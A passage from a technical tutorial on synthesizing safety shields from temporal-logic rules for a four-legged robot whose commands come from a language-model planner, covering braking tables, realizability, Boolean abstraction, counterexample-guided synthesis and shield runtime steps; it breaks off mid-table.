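The shield avoids this by working backwards to compute how much distance the robot needs at each speed. In the first row of the table, any distance of 0 or more is enough, because the robot has not hit anything yet. Each later row requires the robot to go one more step without a collision while braking as hard as it can.

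| Current speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To survive one more step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| To survive two more steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| To survive three more steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

At speed 6, for example, the robot covers at least 4 in the next step. It is then at speed 4, for which the distance in the row above is 2, so it needs 6 in total. The last two rows are the same, so any further rows would be the same too. The winning region is the set of situations where the robot has at least the distance given for its speed in the last row.

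From distance 10 and speed 4, the robot can choose any speed from 2 to 6. At speed 6, it would have a distance of 4 left but need 6. At speed 5, it would have 5 left and need only 4, so 5 is the fastest safe choice. In the next step, the robot has to slow to 3, because at speed 4 it would have a distance of 1 left but need 2.

The same calculation shows how far the robot must be able to see. It needs a distance of 12 at speed 8 and 16 at speed 9. If the distance field has four bits, its largest value is 15, and the robot cannot tell a wall at distance 15 from an open field. The shield must then limit the robot to speed 8, even though the speed field goes up to 15.

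### An obstacle that keeps coming

The rule becomes unrealizable if a moving obstacle replaces the wall and the environment can bring it closer by 1 in each step, in addition to the robot's own movement. The robot can stop, but the obstacle can keep approaching, and after enough steps the distance falls below 0 whatever the robot does.

The engineer might decide that the robot isn't to blame for such a collision, and require only that it be at rest whenever the distance is 0 or less. This rule is realizable, but the robot has to leave more room. At speed 5, it needs a distance of 7. The distance falls by 4 while the robot slows to speed 3 and the obstacle approaches by 1, and the robot then needs another 3 to stop.

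| Current speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed, wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Distance needed, approaching obstacle | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

If the robot is at distance 10 and moving at speed 4, choosing speed 5 leaves a distance of at most 5, which is too little. Choosing speed 4 leaves at least 5, and the robot needs 4, so the fastest safe choice drops from 5 to 4.

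The new rule is easier to keep because it allows contact as long as the robot is standing still. That may be fine when a person walks up and touches the robot, but it does not protect a robot that stops in the path of a truck.

### Comparing values from different steps

In the braking rules, the next distance equals the current distance minus the next speed. This compares values from different control steps, which the decidable form of LTL modulo theories does not allow. A rule can use "next" when all the values it compares belong to the same step, as in "next (y > x)", but it cannot compare the next y with the current x.

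If a rule doesn't compare values across steps, only the truth values of its literals affect later steps, and these have finitely many combinations. The exact numbers can be discarded after each step. A comparison across steps lets a variable carry its exact value forward. A rule can then make x increase by one, decrease by one or stay the same, depending on whether x is 0, so x works as a counter. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every rule of this kind whether it can be kept.

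*First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (Winkler, 2025) cites a proof that realizability over the integers is undecidable even without addition, when rules only compare variables with each other and with constants.

The simplest solution is to give every variable finitely many values. SafeTap's slope assumption compares two steps, but the slope field has only 32 values, so an engineer could write the assumption as 32 rules such as "if the slope is 7, the next slope is between 5 and 9". Each literal then refers to only one step. Because this expansion exists, Rodríguez and Sánchez can write the assumption more compactly with bitvector subtraction. The drawback is a larger number of states, although the braking example, with 16 speeds and 16 distances, has only 256.

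**Anticipation.** Kim and colleagues found a method that keeps real numbers. Their example is an agent on a line at position x, which chooses a step a and moves to x + a. The natural description uses an operator for previous values, so that the current x equals the previous x plus the previous a. That operator makes the problem undecidable. However, the next position is already known when the agent chooses its step, so a rule can use x + a in place of the next x.

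To do this, Kim and colleagues divide the line into finitely many regions. For each region, the assumption becomes "if x + a lies in this region, then x lies in this region at the next step". For example, an agent at 0.4 that moves by 1.3 lands in the region from 1 to 2. This is enough to check rules such as "after visiting a region, do not return to it for ten steps". They call the formulas that can be rewritten this way the *anticipation fragment* and prove that realizability is decidable for it.

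The method requires the engineer to know how the robot's commands change the quantities that the rules mention. The change must be deterministic, and the numbers of regions and steps must be finite. The rewritten assumption loses information, because it lets the environment place the agent anywhere in the region, whereas the real agent would be at 1.7. A shield that handles every position in the region also handles the real one, but rules that the agent could keep may be judged unrealizable. Smaller regions make this less likely but require more computation.

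Anticipation makes some rules simpler as well. To prevent the agent from going below position 0, Kim and colleagues use the rule "if x is below 1, a is not below −1", which they describe as highly simplified. It lets some bad steps through. For example, from position 0.5 it allows a step of −0.8, which leads to −0.3. The exact rule, "x + a is at least 0", uses only current values.

For braking, the engineer can also put the table of required distances into the rules. A solver then only has to confirm that for every speed and distance in the table's safe region, some new speed within 2 of the old one keeps the robot in the region. If so, the robot can stay there forever and nobody has to solve a game, although finding the region is the difficult part.

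**Solvers for infinite games.** The remaining option is a tool that accepts comparisons across steps but may never finish. In the braking example, each row of the backward computation settles two more speeds, so without a top speed the computation never ends. The required distance also grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a tool that works with linear formulas cannot express the final answer. Setting a top speed solves both problems.

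In other cases, a tool can use *acceleration*, which replaces infinitely many rounds of the backward computation with one general argument. Heim and Dimitrova (2026) use this technique in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*. In one of their games, y counts down to 0, but the system can lower y only when x is 0 or less or the environment permits it. The system can always lower x. The tool has to show that either y falls, or y stays the same and x falls, and that this cannot go on forever. Their method builds such arguments from simpler ones and can reuse them. Another of their games requires nearly the same argument about 200 times, once for each whole-number limit from −200 to 0, and the tool can find it once and apply it to the rest.

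Winkler's procedure also accepts comparisons with previous values, for tasks that end after finitely many steps. Its answers are correct whenever it finishes, and it always finds a strategy if one exists that needs only a bounded number of steps. It always finishes for some classes of rules, including those that only compare variables with each other or with constants over the rational numbers. For the same rules over the integers, the problem is undecidable.

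### Repairing rules that cannot be kept

When a tool reports that rules are unrealizable, the engineer needs to know why. The environment's winning strategy contains the answer, but it may be too large to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a shorter explanation in the form of a fixed list of environment moves that forces a violation whatever the system does.

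They find it by writing out the rules for a limited number of steps. For example, two rules about x and y are realizable over the reals but not over the integers. For one step, the solver looks for an integer x such that every integer y breaks a rule. It finds none, because obligations that fall after the last step count as satisfied. For two steps, it looks for two values of x such that every pair of y values breaks a rule, and it returns x = 1 followed by x = 2. An engineer can easily see the problem from these values, because y would have to be an integer above 1 and below 2.

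For the approaching obstacle, the list would be "approach by 1" nine times. Starting from distance 10 and speed 4, a robot braking as hard as possible is at distance 7 after one step and 6 after two. The distance then falls by 1 per step, to 0 after eight steps and −1 after nine, so a search limited to eight steps would find no list. Finding a list proves that the rules are unrealizable, but if a search finds none, a longer list may still exist.

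Some conflicts cannot be shown by a fixed list of environment moves. Suppose a rule forbids the robot to turn towards a side where an obstacle appears in the next step. The robot could avoid any fixed sequence of obstacles by happening to turn the other way each time, but an environment that places each obstacle according to the robot's latest turn can force a violation immediately. Rodríguez and colleagues call such explanations *conditional*, because the environment's moves depend on what the system has done. Conditional explanations cover every violation that the environment can force within the chosen number of steps. They are harder to compute and to read, so it makes sense to try a fixed list first.

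After finding the conflict, the engineer can weaken a rule, as in the obstacle example, or add an assumption. In Winkler's simple example of adding an assumption, Alice has to set a limit today that will exceed tomorrow's use of computing resources. She can't guarantee this if tomorrow's use can be anything. If she assumes it rises by at most 2 per day, she can choose any limit greater than today's use plus 2.

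An assumption can also be about events that recur. In *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, Maderbacher and Bloem (2025) describe a robot that shuttles between the two ends of a track. It moves at most one position per step, while wind pushes it up to one position in either direction. If the wind always blows from the left, the robot can never get back to the left end, so they assume that the wind blows from each side infinitely often. The resulting program holds the robot's position against a headwind and moves it on when the wind drops or turns. The program works for a track of any length, but the synthesis method may not terminate on other problems.

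A similar repair works for the approaching obstacle. If the obstacle stays still whenever the robot was at rest in the previous step, the original rule becomes realizable, and the distance may never go below 0. The required distances are the same as for the weaker rule (1, 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9), so the fastest safe choice is again 4. The two shields would make the same decision here, but their guarantees differ. The shield for the weaker rule works for any obstacle that approaches by at most 1 per step, but allows contact with a stationary robot. The shield for the original rule excludes contact, but only if the obstacle behaves as assumed.

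A third option is to sort the rules by importance. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) divides them into hard rules, which the system must always follow, and soft rules, which it should follow as far as possible. The tool scores each soft rule on several levels, so partial compliance can earn a partial score. It then searches for the strategy with the best score among those that follow all the hard rules. This is possible for plain LTL because every combination of scores corresponds to an ordinary LTL formula. A simple method could test these formulas for realizability one by one, but the paper solves a single optimization problem instead. In another 2026 paper, Rodríguez and Sánchez extend maximum realizability to LTL modulo theories to get a useful shield from rules that are unrealizable as a whole.

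This suits a pair of rules such as "at most speed 3 on slippery ground" and "always at least speed 5". The first would be hard and the second soft, so the robot would move at speed 5 or more wherever it safely can. Making a safety limit soft just to get a positive result from the tool would be a mistake, because the shield guarantees only the hard rules.

### Realizable rules that are still wrong

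A positive answer can be misleading too. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized *supervisors*, programs that decide what a robot should do next. A supervisor activates a capability such as "move", "grab" or "place" and waits for it to report success or failure. One simulated test task was to fetch bread and butter from a kitchen and put them on a dining table.

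They wrote the rules in GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that tools can solve much faster than the full logic. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the system keeps its guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include safety rules and conditions that must hold infinitely often.

Because capabilities can fail, the environment could make every attempt fail, so the task is impossible without further assumptions. One remedy is to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed. Conner and colleagues first wrote this as "infinitely often, if the robot attempts a move, the move succeeds", which was too weak. The supervisor had to log the error after every failure, and it attempted no move during that step, so the condition held trivially. The environment could therefore make every move fail without violating the assumption, and the delivery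 task stayed unrealizable.

They then added a flag that stays on from the first attempt until a move succeeds. The assumption about the environment became "infinitely often, either the flag is off or a move succeeds". This made the rules realizable but left a loophole, because the supervisor decides whether to attempt a move. If it stops trying after a failure, the flag stays on forever and no move succeeds. The assumption is then false, and the supervisor no longer has to deliver anything.

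Conner and colleagues ran the synthesis tool with two encodings and 22 orders of declaring the variables. Because of this loophole, all 44 strategies contained a trap from which the robot could never finish the task. In one, the supervisor keeps activating "place" forever and the robot never moves again. The same kind of trap appeared in a version of the task with closed doors and in a supervisor for a drone. Memory use was too close to that of the sound delivery rules (within 6%) to reveal the problem, though the realizability check took 1.4 to 2 times as long. Adding a rule that the supervisor must keep retrying did not help. They wrote it as another guarantee that must hold infinitely often, and the supervisor no longer has to meet those guarantees once an assumption is broken.

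A shield with only safety rules can have a similar problem. In the braking example, the distance is a sensor reading and therefore an environment variable. An engineer might add the assumption that the distance is never negative, because the sensor cannot report negative values. From distance 4 and speed 6, the robot is bound to hit the wall. But hitting the wall would require a negative distance, which violates the assumption, so the tool counts the situation as won. The tool would then accept the proposed speed of 6, which the shield is meant to block.

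Conner and colleagues test for this problem before synthesis. Rules are *well-separated* if the system cannot force the environment to break the assumptions made about it. The tool checks this by removing all restrictions on the system and giving it an impossible goal. If the system can still win from a situation reachable under those assumptions, it must do so by making an assumption fail. The tool can also narrow the assumptions down to a small set that causes the problem.

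In experiments by Conner and colleagues, the test flagged every specification that led to a trap, but it also flagged others that produced good supervisors. Most of the delivery specifications failed because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The supervisor had its own rule against grabbing a second item, but the test removes the system's rules, so the robot could grab twice and reach a state that the assumption excluded. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one. This removed that warning from all seven specifications they tried, without changing the strategy. Five then passed the test, but the two with the retry loophole still failed.

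A warning does not prove that a strategy is bad, so they also check the finished strategy with an *auditor*. It treats the strategy as a graph whose nodes are states and follows every edge reachable from the starting state. It reports states with no way forward and steps in which a capability gives no result or more than one. It also looks for cycles from which no path leads to the goal, which is how it found the traps. For the strategies in their experiments, the search time grows linearly with the size of the graph. If the auditor finds a defect, the software does not turn the strategy into a robot program.

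They recommend requiring the supervisor to ensure that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches the goal or an attempt fails. This removes the loophole because the supervisor no longer depends on a promise that it can break. The formulation worked with both encodings in all six of their comparisons. However, its guarantee is weaker, since the supervisor is guaranteed to reach the goal only if finitely many attempts fail.

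A clean audit has a similar limit, because it shows only that a path to the goal exists from every state the supervisor can reach, and the robot might repeat a cycle forever without taking that path. The result also depends on what the engineer enters as the goal. The drone's goal was "finished or failed", so a strategy could pass the audit by always leaving a way to abort and land. In several test flights, the drone lost track of its position, and the supervisor logged the failure and had it land.

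## Computing the shield from the rules

When the rules are realizable and free of loopholes, a synthesis tool can compute the shield before the robot starts moving. The tool first translates the rules into true/false rules and solves the game for those. It then builds a *provider*, the part of the shield that turns a true/false answer back into a number.

Two rules are enough to show the whole procedure. In each control step, the environment chooses an integer x and the system then chooses an integer y:

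- always, if x is at most 9, the next y must be at least 10;
- always, if x is at least 10, y must be at most x.

The numbers have no physical meaning but are easy to follow by hand. The rules are realizable because y = 10 always satisfies them.

### Translating the rules

The rules contain three comparisons: x ≤ 9, y ≥ 10 and y ≤ x. ("x is at least 10" is the negation of the first.) The tool replaces them with three true/false variables, a, b and c:

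- always (a → next b);
- always (not a → c).

These two formulas alone are too easy to satisfy. The system could make b and c true in every step, although no y is both at least 10 and at most x when x is 9. If the second rule required y to be strictly less than x, the two formulas would still be realizable, but the integer rules would not, like the earlier pair with 2 in place of 10.

The tool therefore adds a constraint that records which of the eight combinations of a, b and c are possible. *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) calls the eight combinations *choices*.

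| a: x ≤ 9 | b: y ≥ 10 | c: y ≤ x | Values of y | Possible when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | none | never |
| true | true | false | 10 or more | x ≤ 9 |
| true | false | true | x or less | x ≤ 9 |
| true | false | false | from x + 1 to 9 | x ≤ 8 |
| false | true | true | from 10 to x | x ≥ 10 |
| false | true | false | x + 1 or more | x ≥ 10 |
| false | false | true | 9 or less | x ≥ 10 |
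| false | false | false | none | never |

Because the environment moves first, its x determines which choices the system still has. A set of available choices is a *reaction*. Eight choices give 2^8 = 256 conceivable reactions, but only three of them occur:

- If x is 8 or less, the system can choose a y of at least 10, a y of at most x, or a y from x + 1 to 9.
- If x is 9, it can choose a y of at least 10 or a y of at most 9. There is no integer left between the two.
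- If x is 10 or more, it can choose a y from 10 to x, a y above x, or a y of at most 9.

The simplest way to find these reactions is to test all 256 sets with an SMT solver. For each set, the solver looks for an x that makes every choice in the set possible and every other choice impossible. For the set that contains only the second and third rows of the table, it finds x = 9. For any set that contains both the second and fifth rows, it finds no such x, because x cannot be both at most 9 and at least 10.

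The tool then gives the environment one new variable for each reaction: e1 for x ≤ 8, e2 for x = 9 and e3 for x ≥ 10. Exactly one of them is true in each step. The extra constraint can be written in three lines:

- if e1, then a is true, and b and c are not both true;
- if e2, then a is true, and exactly one of b and c is true;
- if e3, then a is false, and at least one of b and c is true.

The two translated rules and this constraint form the Boolean abstraction, which no longer mentions any numbers.

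### Why the translation preserves realizability

The abstraction is realizable exactly when the original rules are. Rodríguez and Sánchez prove this by showing that a player who can win either game can also win the other.

Suppose the system has a winning strategy for the true/false game, and the environment plays x = 12 in the integer game. This x belongs to e3, so the system looks up its winning answer to e3, which might be "b and c both true". It then picks a y that makes both comparisons true, such as 10. A suitable y always exists because the constraint only allows choices that are possible for that x. The comparisons now have the same truth values in both games, and the rules depend only on these values, so the system wins the integer game too.

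If the environment has a winning strategy for the true/false game and this strategy plays e2, the environment can play x = 9 in the integer game. Any y the system answers with makes one of the choices listed for e2 true, and the strategy has a reply to each of them. The environment therefore wins the integer game as well. One of the two players always has a winning strategy in games of this kind, so these two cases are the only ones.

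The argument fails for rules that compare values from different steps, because the system could no longer pick just any y that fits the choice.

### Solving the true/false game

The system only has to remember whether x was at most 9 in the previous step. If it was, y must now be at least 10. The machine therefore needs two states, and the table shows which values of y are safe in each.

| Is y ≥ 10 due? | x ≤ 8 | x = 9 | x ≥ 10 |
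|---|---|---|---|
| no | any y | any y | y ≤ x |
| yes | y ≥ 10 | y ≥ 10 | 10 ≤ y ≤ x |

The next state is "due" if x is 9 or less and "not due" if x is 10 or more. Nothing is due in the first control step.

Every cell contains at least one value, since 10 is safe in all of them. The system can never get stuck, so both states belong to the winning region.

The version with y strictly less than x has an empty cell. If y ≥ 10 is due and the environment plays x = 10, the system has no valid y, so the "due" state is lost. From "not due", the environment can play x = 9, which leads to "due" whatever the system does, so that state is lost too and the rules are unrealizable. The tool works backwards from the failure, as in the braking example, but with a handful of true/false situations instead of speeds and distances.

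### A shield around one controller

There are two ways to turn the solved game into a shield. One starts from a single winning strategy, which is what an LTL synthesis tool normally returns. For the two rules, the tool might return a controller that makes b true in every step and makes c true exactly when x is at least 10. This means that y is always at least 10, and is at most x whenever x is at least 10. The controller needs only one state, because it always acts as if the rules required y ≥ 10 in the current step.

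The shield runs this controller alongside the planner. In each step, the controller reads x and selects a truth value for each of the three comparisons. If the planner's y gives the comparisons those values, the shield lets it through. Otherwise, the provider computes a y that does.

The sequence of truth values is then always one that the controller could have produced. The shielded robot therefore satisfies every rule that the controller satisfies, which is the main advantage of a controller-based shield. This includes liveness rules such as "after a disturbance, the robot eventually walks".

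The disadvantage is that it can override many safe commands. For example, walking at speed 2 without jumping satisfies all five of SafeTap's system rules, so a synthesis tool could return a controller that always walks at speed 3 or less. A shield built around that controller would turn every gallop into a slow walk, even on a dry, level floor. None of the rules favours speed, so the synthesis process doesn't favour faster controllers.

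### A shield from the winning region

The shield can instead keep the whole table of safe values. It finds the cell for its current state and the current x, and lets the planner's command through if the cell contains it. It overrides a command only when that command would make a later violation unavoidable, so it is as permissive as the rules allow.

A region-based shield works only for safety rules, which include liveness rules that the engineer has given a deadline.

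Computing a region-based shield also takes more work, because it must cover every situation the planner might steer into. A tool that needs only one strategy can stop once it finds one and ignore situations that strategy never reaches. For safety rules, the backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, but the number of situations can double with each extra fact the shield has to track.

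| | Controller-based shield | Region-based shield |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it can enforce | all rules in LTL | safety rules, including deadlines |
| Commands it lets through | those that match the controller's choice | all commands after which the rules can still be kept |
| What the tool computes | one winning strategy | every winning situation and its safe moves |
| Main drawback | may override safe commands | larger computation, no open-ended liveness rules |

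If the engineer can give every liveness rule a deadline, the region-based shield is usually the better choice for a robot that takes instructions from a person or a language model, because an operator will soon lose patience with one that ignores safe instructions.

### Leaving out cases to save time

The tool can speed up the translation by skipping some reactions. In the example, the system has two choices when x is 9, and the same two plus a third when x is 8 or less. The environment gains nothing by playing 5 instead of 9, because the system can answer 5 in every way it can answer 9. The tool can therefore drop the reaction for x ≤ 8 without affecting the verdict. More generally, once the tool has found a reaction, it can skip every larger set of choices that contains it.

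This is harmless when the only question is whether the rules are realizable, but it can make a shield more intrusive. When x = 5 occurs, the shield treats it like x = 9. The abstraction no longer includes the choice "y from x + 1 to 9", so if the planner proposes y = 7, the shield overrides it, even though 7 is safe when nothing is due.

The next table compares the shields for x = 5 when nothing is due. All three proposed values are safe.

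| Shield | y = 12 | y = 7 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-based, all three reactions | passes | passes | passes |
| Region-based, without the reaction for x ≤ 8 | passes | overridden | passes |
| Controller-based, with y always at least 10 | passes | overridden | overridden |

A region-based shield could avoid the unnecessary override by working out the truth values for x = 5 and y = 7 directly, then checking that they break no rule and that the next state is winning. This works because dropping the reaction does not change which states are winning. The shield would need the list of choices only to find a replacement, because the planner's command is already proof that the combination is possible.

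### Computing the replacement value

When the shield overrides a command, it chooses which comparisons should be true, but the robot needs a number. *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) uses an SMT solver to compute that number in every control step. If x is 12 and the chosen combination is "b and c both true", the solver looks for a y with y ≥ 10 and y ≤ 12. It always finds one because the abstraction contains only combinations that some y can satisfy.

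This has the disadvantage that a solver has to run on the robot. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024) replaces the solver with functions computed in advance. A *Skolem function* takes the environment's values and returns values for the system that always satisfy a given condition. For the condition y > x, one such function is h(x) = x + 1. The provider needs one function for each pair of a reaction and a choice.

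The paper's example uses the same two rules with the constant 2 in place of 10, and a tool called AEval produces functions that return 2 in every case that can occur. With the constants used here, the provider would return 10. In the paper's benchmarks, computing the functions took about two seconds, and the finished provider was 50 to 60 times faster than the solver.

The precomputed functions are also predictable, because each always gives the same output for the same input. An SMT solver may return any value that satisfies the constraints, and it can return different values for the same query. In a test with the two rules, it gave a different answer from its usual one in 20 of 400 cases. Across the benchmarks, between 2% and 15% of the outputs differed from the expected pattern. All of these outputs satisfied the rules, but an engineer who replays a recording to find a fault would prefer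 the robot to repeat what it did.

#### Staying close to the planner's command

A replacement should also be close to what the planner wanted. Rodríguez and colleagues allow the functions to take an additional input z, which can be the planner's proposal, and add the condition that no other permitted value is closer to z. For a y from 10 to x, the resulting function is

h(x, z) = min(max(z, 10), x).

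If x is 12, the shield changes a proposal of 15 to 12 and a proposal of 3 to 10, and leaves a proposal of 11 unchanged.

The phrase "no other permitted value" adds a "for all" inside the condition, which AEval cannot process directly. The tool must first rewrite the condition into an equivalent one without the "for all", a step called *quantifier elimination*. This is possible for linear arithmetic over the integers and over the reals. If the engineer adds a condition that cannot always be met, such as "y is below 100" when y must exceed an x that has no upper limit, no function exists and the engineer has to relax the condition.

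Such a provider finds the closest value only within the choice it receives. With the controller that keeps y at 10 or more, a proposal of 7 becomes 10 even where 7 is safe. A region-based shield must also select among choices when several are safe. If x is 12, nothing is due, and the planner proposes 15, the shield could pick a y from 10 to 12 or a y of at most 9. It should compute the closest value in each choice, 12 and 9, and use 12 because it is closer to 15.

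For rules about single fields of a command, the functions are simple. For example, the closest speed that satisfies "at most 3" is the smaller of 3 and the proposed speed. Rodríguez and Sánchez also use precomputed functions for their robot's bitvectors. These functions can test individual bits, for instance returning x + 1 if the top bit of x is 1, and returning 0 otherwise.

### The cost in 2023

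When Rodríguez and Sánchez introduced the Boolean abstraction, the translation was by far the slowest step. It could take hours, while Strix, the LTL synthesis tool they used, needed less than seven seconds for each translated specification.

The researchers compared three ways to search for the reactions. The *brute-force* method tests every set of choices. The other two use a SAT solver, a program for true/false formulas, to keep track of the sets still worth testing. When a set is impossible, these methods look for a smaller group of conflicting choices within it, which rules out every other set containing that group. In the example with x and y, no value of x allows both "y of 10 or more, with x ≤ 9" and "y from 10 to x, with x ≥ 10", so this conflict eliminates 64 of the 256 sets. The *nested* method uses a second SAT search to find more of these conflicts. Both SAT-based methods also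 skip reactions that an environment would never prefer.

The table gives the translation times in seconds for artificial rules with two variables.

| Literals | Brute force | One SAT search | Nested SAT searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2,842 | 109 | 17 |
| 5 | no result | 7,151 | 69 |
| 6 | no result | no result | 402 |
| 7 | no result | no result | 3,596 |

Brute force was therefore impractical beyond four literals. With six literals, the nested method needed 14,733 solver queries, a tiny fraction of what brute force would need.

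Dividing the literals into *clusters* that share no variables also helps, because the tool can translate each cluster separately. The largest cluster in the 2023 experiments had 12 literals and came from a specification for a train. The nested method took 6,571 seconds (nearly two hours) on it, and the other two methods did not finish.

### Checking only what the strategy uses

These times are now out of date, because Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2025), in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, no longer compute all the reactions before solving the game. Their method starts with the translation that is too easy, uses an LTL tool to find a strategy, and then checks whether the strategy can be carried out with actual numbers. If not, it adds a constraint that rules out the impossible move and tries again.

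For the two rules, the environment controls a (x ≤ 9), because this comparison contains only x, and the system controls b (y ≥ 10) and c (y ≤ x). The procedure might go as follows:

1. The LTL tool returns a strategy that makes b and c true in every step.
2. An SMT solver checks each move. When x is at most 9, no y is both at least 10 and at most x, so the move is impossible.
3. The solver works out when the combination is possible, which is when x is at least 10. The method adds the constraint "if b and c are both true, a is false".
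4. The LTL tool returns a new strategy, in which b is always true and c is true only when x is at least 10.
5. The solver finds that y = 10 works for every move, and the method stops.

One additional constraint was enough. The method did not need to distinguish 9 from 8, because neither strategy used a value of y from x + 1 to 9.

If the LTL tool reports that the rules are unrealizable, the method checks the environment's strategy in the same way. If the environment wins only by making "slope above 8" and "slope below 3" true at the same time, which is impossible, the method adds an assumption that excludes this combination and continues.

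For rules that do not compare values from different steps, the procedure always finishes with the correct answer. In the worst case, it must add as many constraints as there are conceivable reactions, but in practice it needs far fewer.

On a MacBook Air with an M1 processor, the 12-literal cluster that had taken 6,571 seconds took 1 second. Of the 25 benchmark problems, 24 took 1 second each. The largest, the whole train specification with 19 variables and 26 literals, took 2 seconds.

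In the same comparison, the older method had not finished the whole train specification after 12 hours. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the older method does much better when it translates the clusters separately. In their 2024 paper on precomputed functions, Rodríguez and colleagues did this for a version of the train specification with 36 literals, and translation and synthesis together took 9,219 seconds, which is still thousands of times longer than 2 seconds.

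The new method is less suitable for region-based shields. It checks only the moves in the strategy it finds, so the rest of the game may still contain moves that no numerical values can satisfy. A winning region computed from that game could include a situation where the only escape is one of these impossible moves, and the planner might steer the robot into it. To prevent this, the tool would have to keep checking and adding constraints until every situation in the region had a feasible response to anything the environment can do. The reported times are for finding a single strategy, which is all a controller-based shield needs.

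### Rules that look back one step

The 2025 method can also handle rules that compare values from different steps. Suppose a robot chooses the gap y between itself and a person, and the person moves x closer in the next step. The rule requires x to always be less than the previous y. If x is always at most 9, the robot can satisfy the rule by always leaving a gap of 10.

The method first replaces "the previous y" with a new variable p and lets the environment choose its value. This makes the environment too strong, because it can now play x = 9 and p = 9 in every step and break the rule, whatever gap the robot actually left. If the system wins against this stronger environment, the original rules are realizable. If it loses, as it does here, the method has to check whether the environment chose a value of p that differs from the actual previous y.

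The method looks at pairs of consecutive steps. The environment can make its winning move only when p is at most 9. If the robot left a gap of 10, p should be 10 in the next step, so that move would be impossible. The method therefore adds the fact "if p is at most 9 in the next step, y is at most 9 in this step", which is always true because p stands for the previous y. With this fact added, the system wins by playing y = 10.

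Rodríguez and colleagues call facts of this kind *reactive tautologies*. With unbounded integers or reals, the method may keep adding them forever, which is unavoidable because the problem is undecidable. With bitvectors and other bounded numbers, there are only finitely many such facts, so the method always finishes.

One example is a water tank whose level must stay between 0 and 1,000. At each step, the environment chooses an amount below 40, and the level must rise or fall by more than that amount. One strategy the method finds is to let the tank fill until it is nearly full, or drain until it is nearly empty. The same moves work at most water levels, so the method does not need a separate case for each level. Synthesis often takes about as long with 32-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. A translation that gave every possible value its own true/false variable would need 256 variables for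 an 8-bit number and over four billion for a 32-bit one.

### SafeTap's tools

A Python program called ShieldBit computes the shield for the four-legged robot using the counterexample-guided method. It sends questions about bitvectors to the SMT solver Z3 and the true/false games to Strix. It stores the resulting automaton in the Hanoi Omega-Automata (HOA) format, a standard text format that lists an automaton's states and the conditions for moving between them. At run time, the shield looks up the right transition and calls a Skolem function if it needs a replacement.

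Rodríguez and Sánchez explain that the stored machine could control the robot by itself, but they use its output only when a command needs correcting. This sounds like a controller-based shield, which would also explain how it can enforce their liveness rule about walking after a disturbance. However, they also say the shield changes a command only if necessary. A single strategy does not guarantee this, because it does not record which other commands would have been safe. It is therefore unclear how many safe commands their shield overrides.

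No synthesis time was reported, but the rules are small. The five system rules contain ten literals, each about a single field of the command or the sensor word. The largest cluster is the three literals about speed (at most 3, at most 5 and above 10), which allow only four combinations of truth values, for speeds of 0–3, 4–5, 6–10 and 11–15. Even the brute-force method of 2023 could have translated these rules in seconds.

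The assumption that the slope changes by at most two levels per step is harder. Expressing it without referring to the previous step takes 31 literals, one for each threshold between the 32 slope values, all in the same cluster. The general translation methods of 2023 could handle far fewer. The counterexample-guided method can work with the original comparison between two steps, and it is certain to finish because the slope field has only five bits.

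## Running the shield between the language model and the robot

After synthesis, the engineer installs the finished shield on the robot, where it runs once in every control step. A region-based shield works as follows:

1. It reads the sensors and the planner's latest command.
2. It classifies the sensor reading. In the example with x and y, this means finding out whether x is 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more.
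3. It evaluates the literals. The shield now has actual numbers for both the reading and the command, so every comparison in the rules is either true or false.
4. It tests the move by checking whether the winning region has a transition from the current state with these truth values.
5. If there is one, it sends the command to the robot unchanged. If not, it selects truth values that the winning region allows, and the provider computes a replacement command that has them.
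6. It updates its state with the command it has sent to the robot.

Rodríguez and colleagues introduced this procedure in their 2025 AAAI paper. Their shield tracks a set of current states instead of one, because a winning region can contain several transitions that have the same truth values but lead to different states. A command passes if at least one state in the set allows it.

The last step must use the executed command, which may differ from the proposed one. Suppose a robot is moving at speed 6 and can change its speed by at most 2 per control step. The planner proposes speed 0, but the shield sends 4, the lowest speed the robot can reach in one control step. If the shield recorded the proposed 0, it would accept another 0 in the next control step, although the robot cannot get from 4 to 0. It would also calculate the braking distance as if the robot were standing still.

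In a controller-based shield, the test in step 4 compares against the internal controller's choice. Updating the state is simpler because whatever the shield sends has the controller's truth values, so the controller moves to its own next state.

### Five control steps with x and y

The two rules about x and y show how differently the two kinds of shield can behave. If x is at most 9, the next y must be at least 10, and if x is at least 10, y must be at most x. In the table, the environment sets x to 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the planner proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11 for y. The controller-based shield in the last column contains a controller that always outputs 10.

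| Step | x | Is y ≥ 10 due? | Safe values of y | Proposed y | Region-based shield sends | Controller-based shield sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | no | 15 or less | 6 | 6 | **10** |
| 2 | 15 | no | 15 or less | 5 | 5 | **10** |
| 3 | 7 | no | all | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | yes | 10 or more | 16 | 16 | 16 |
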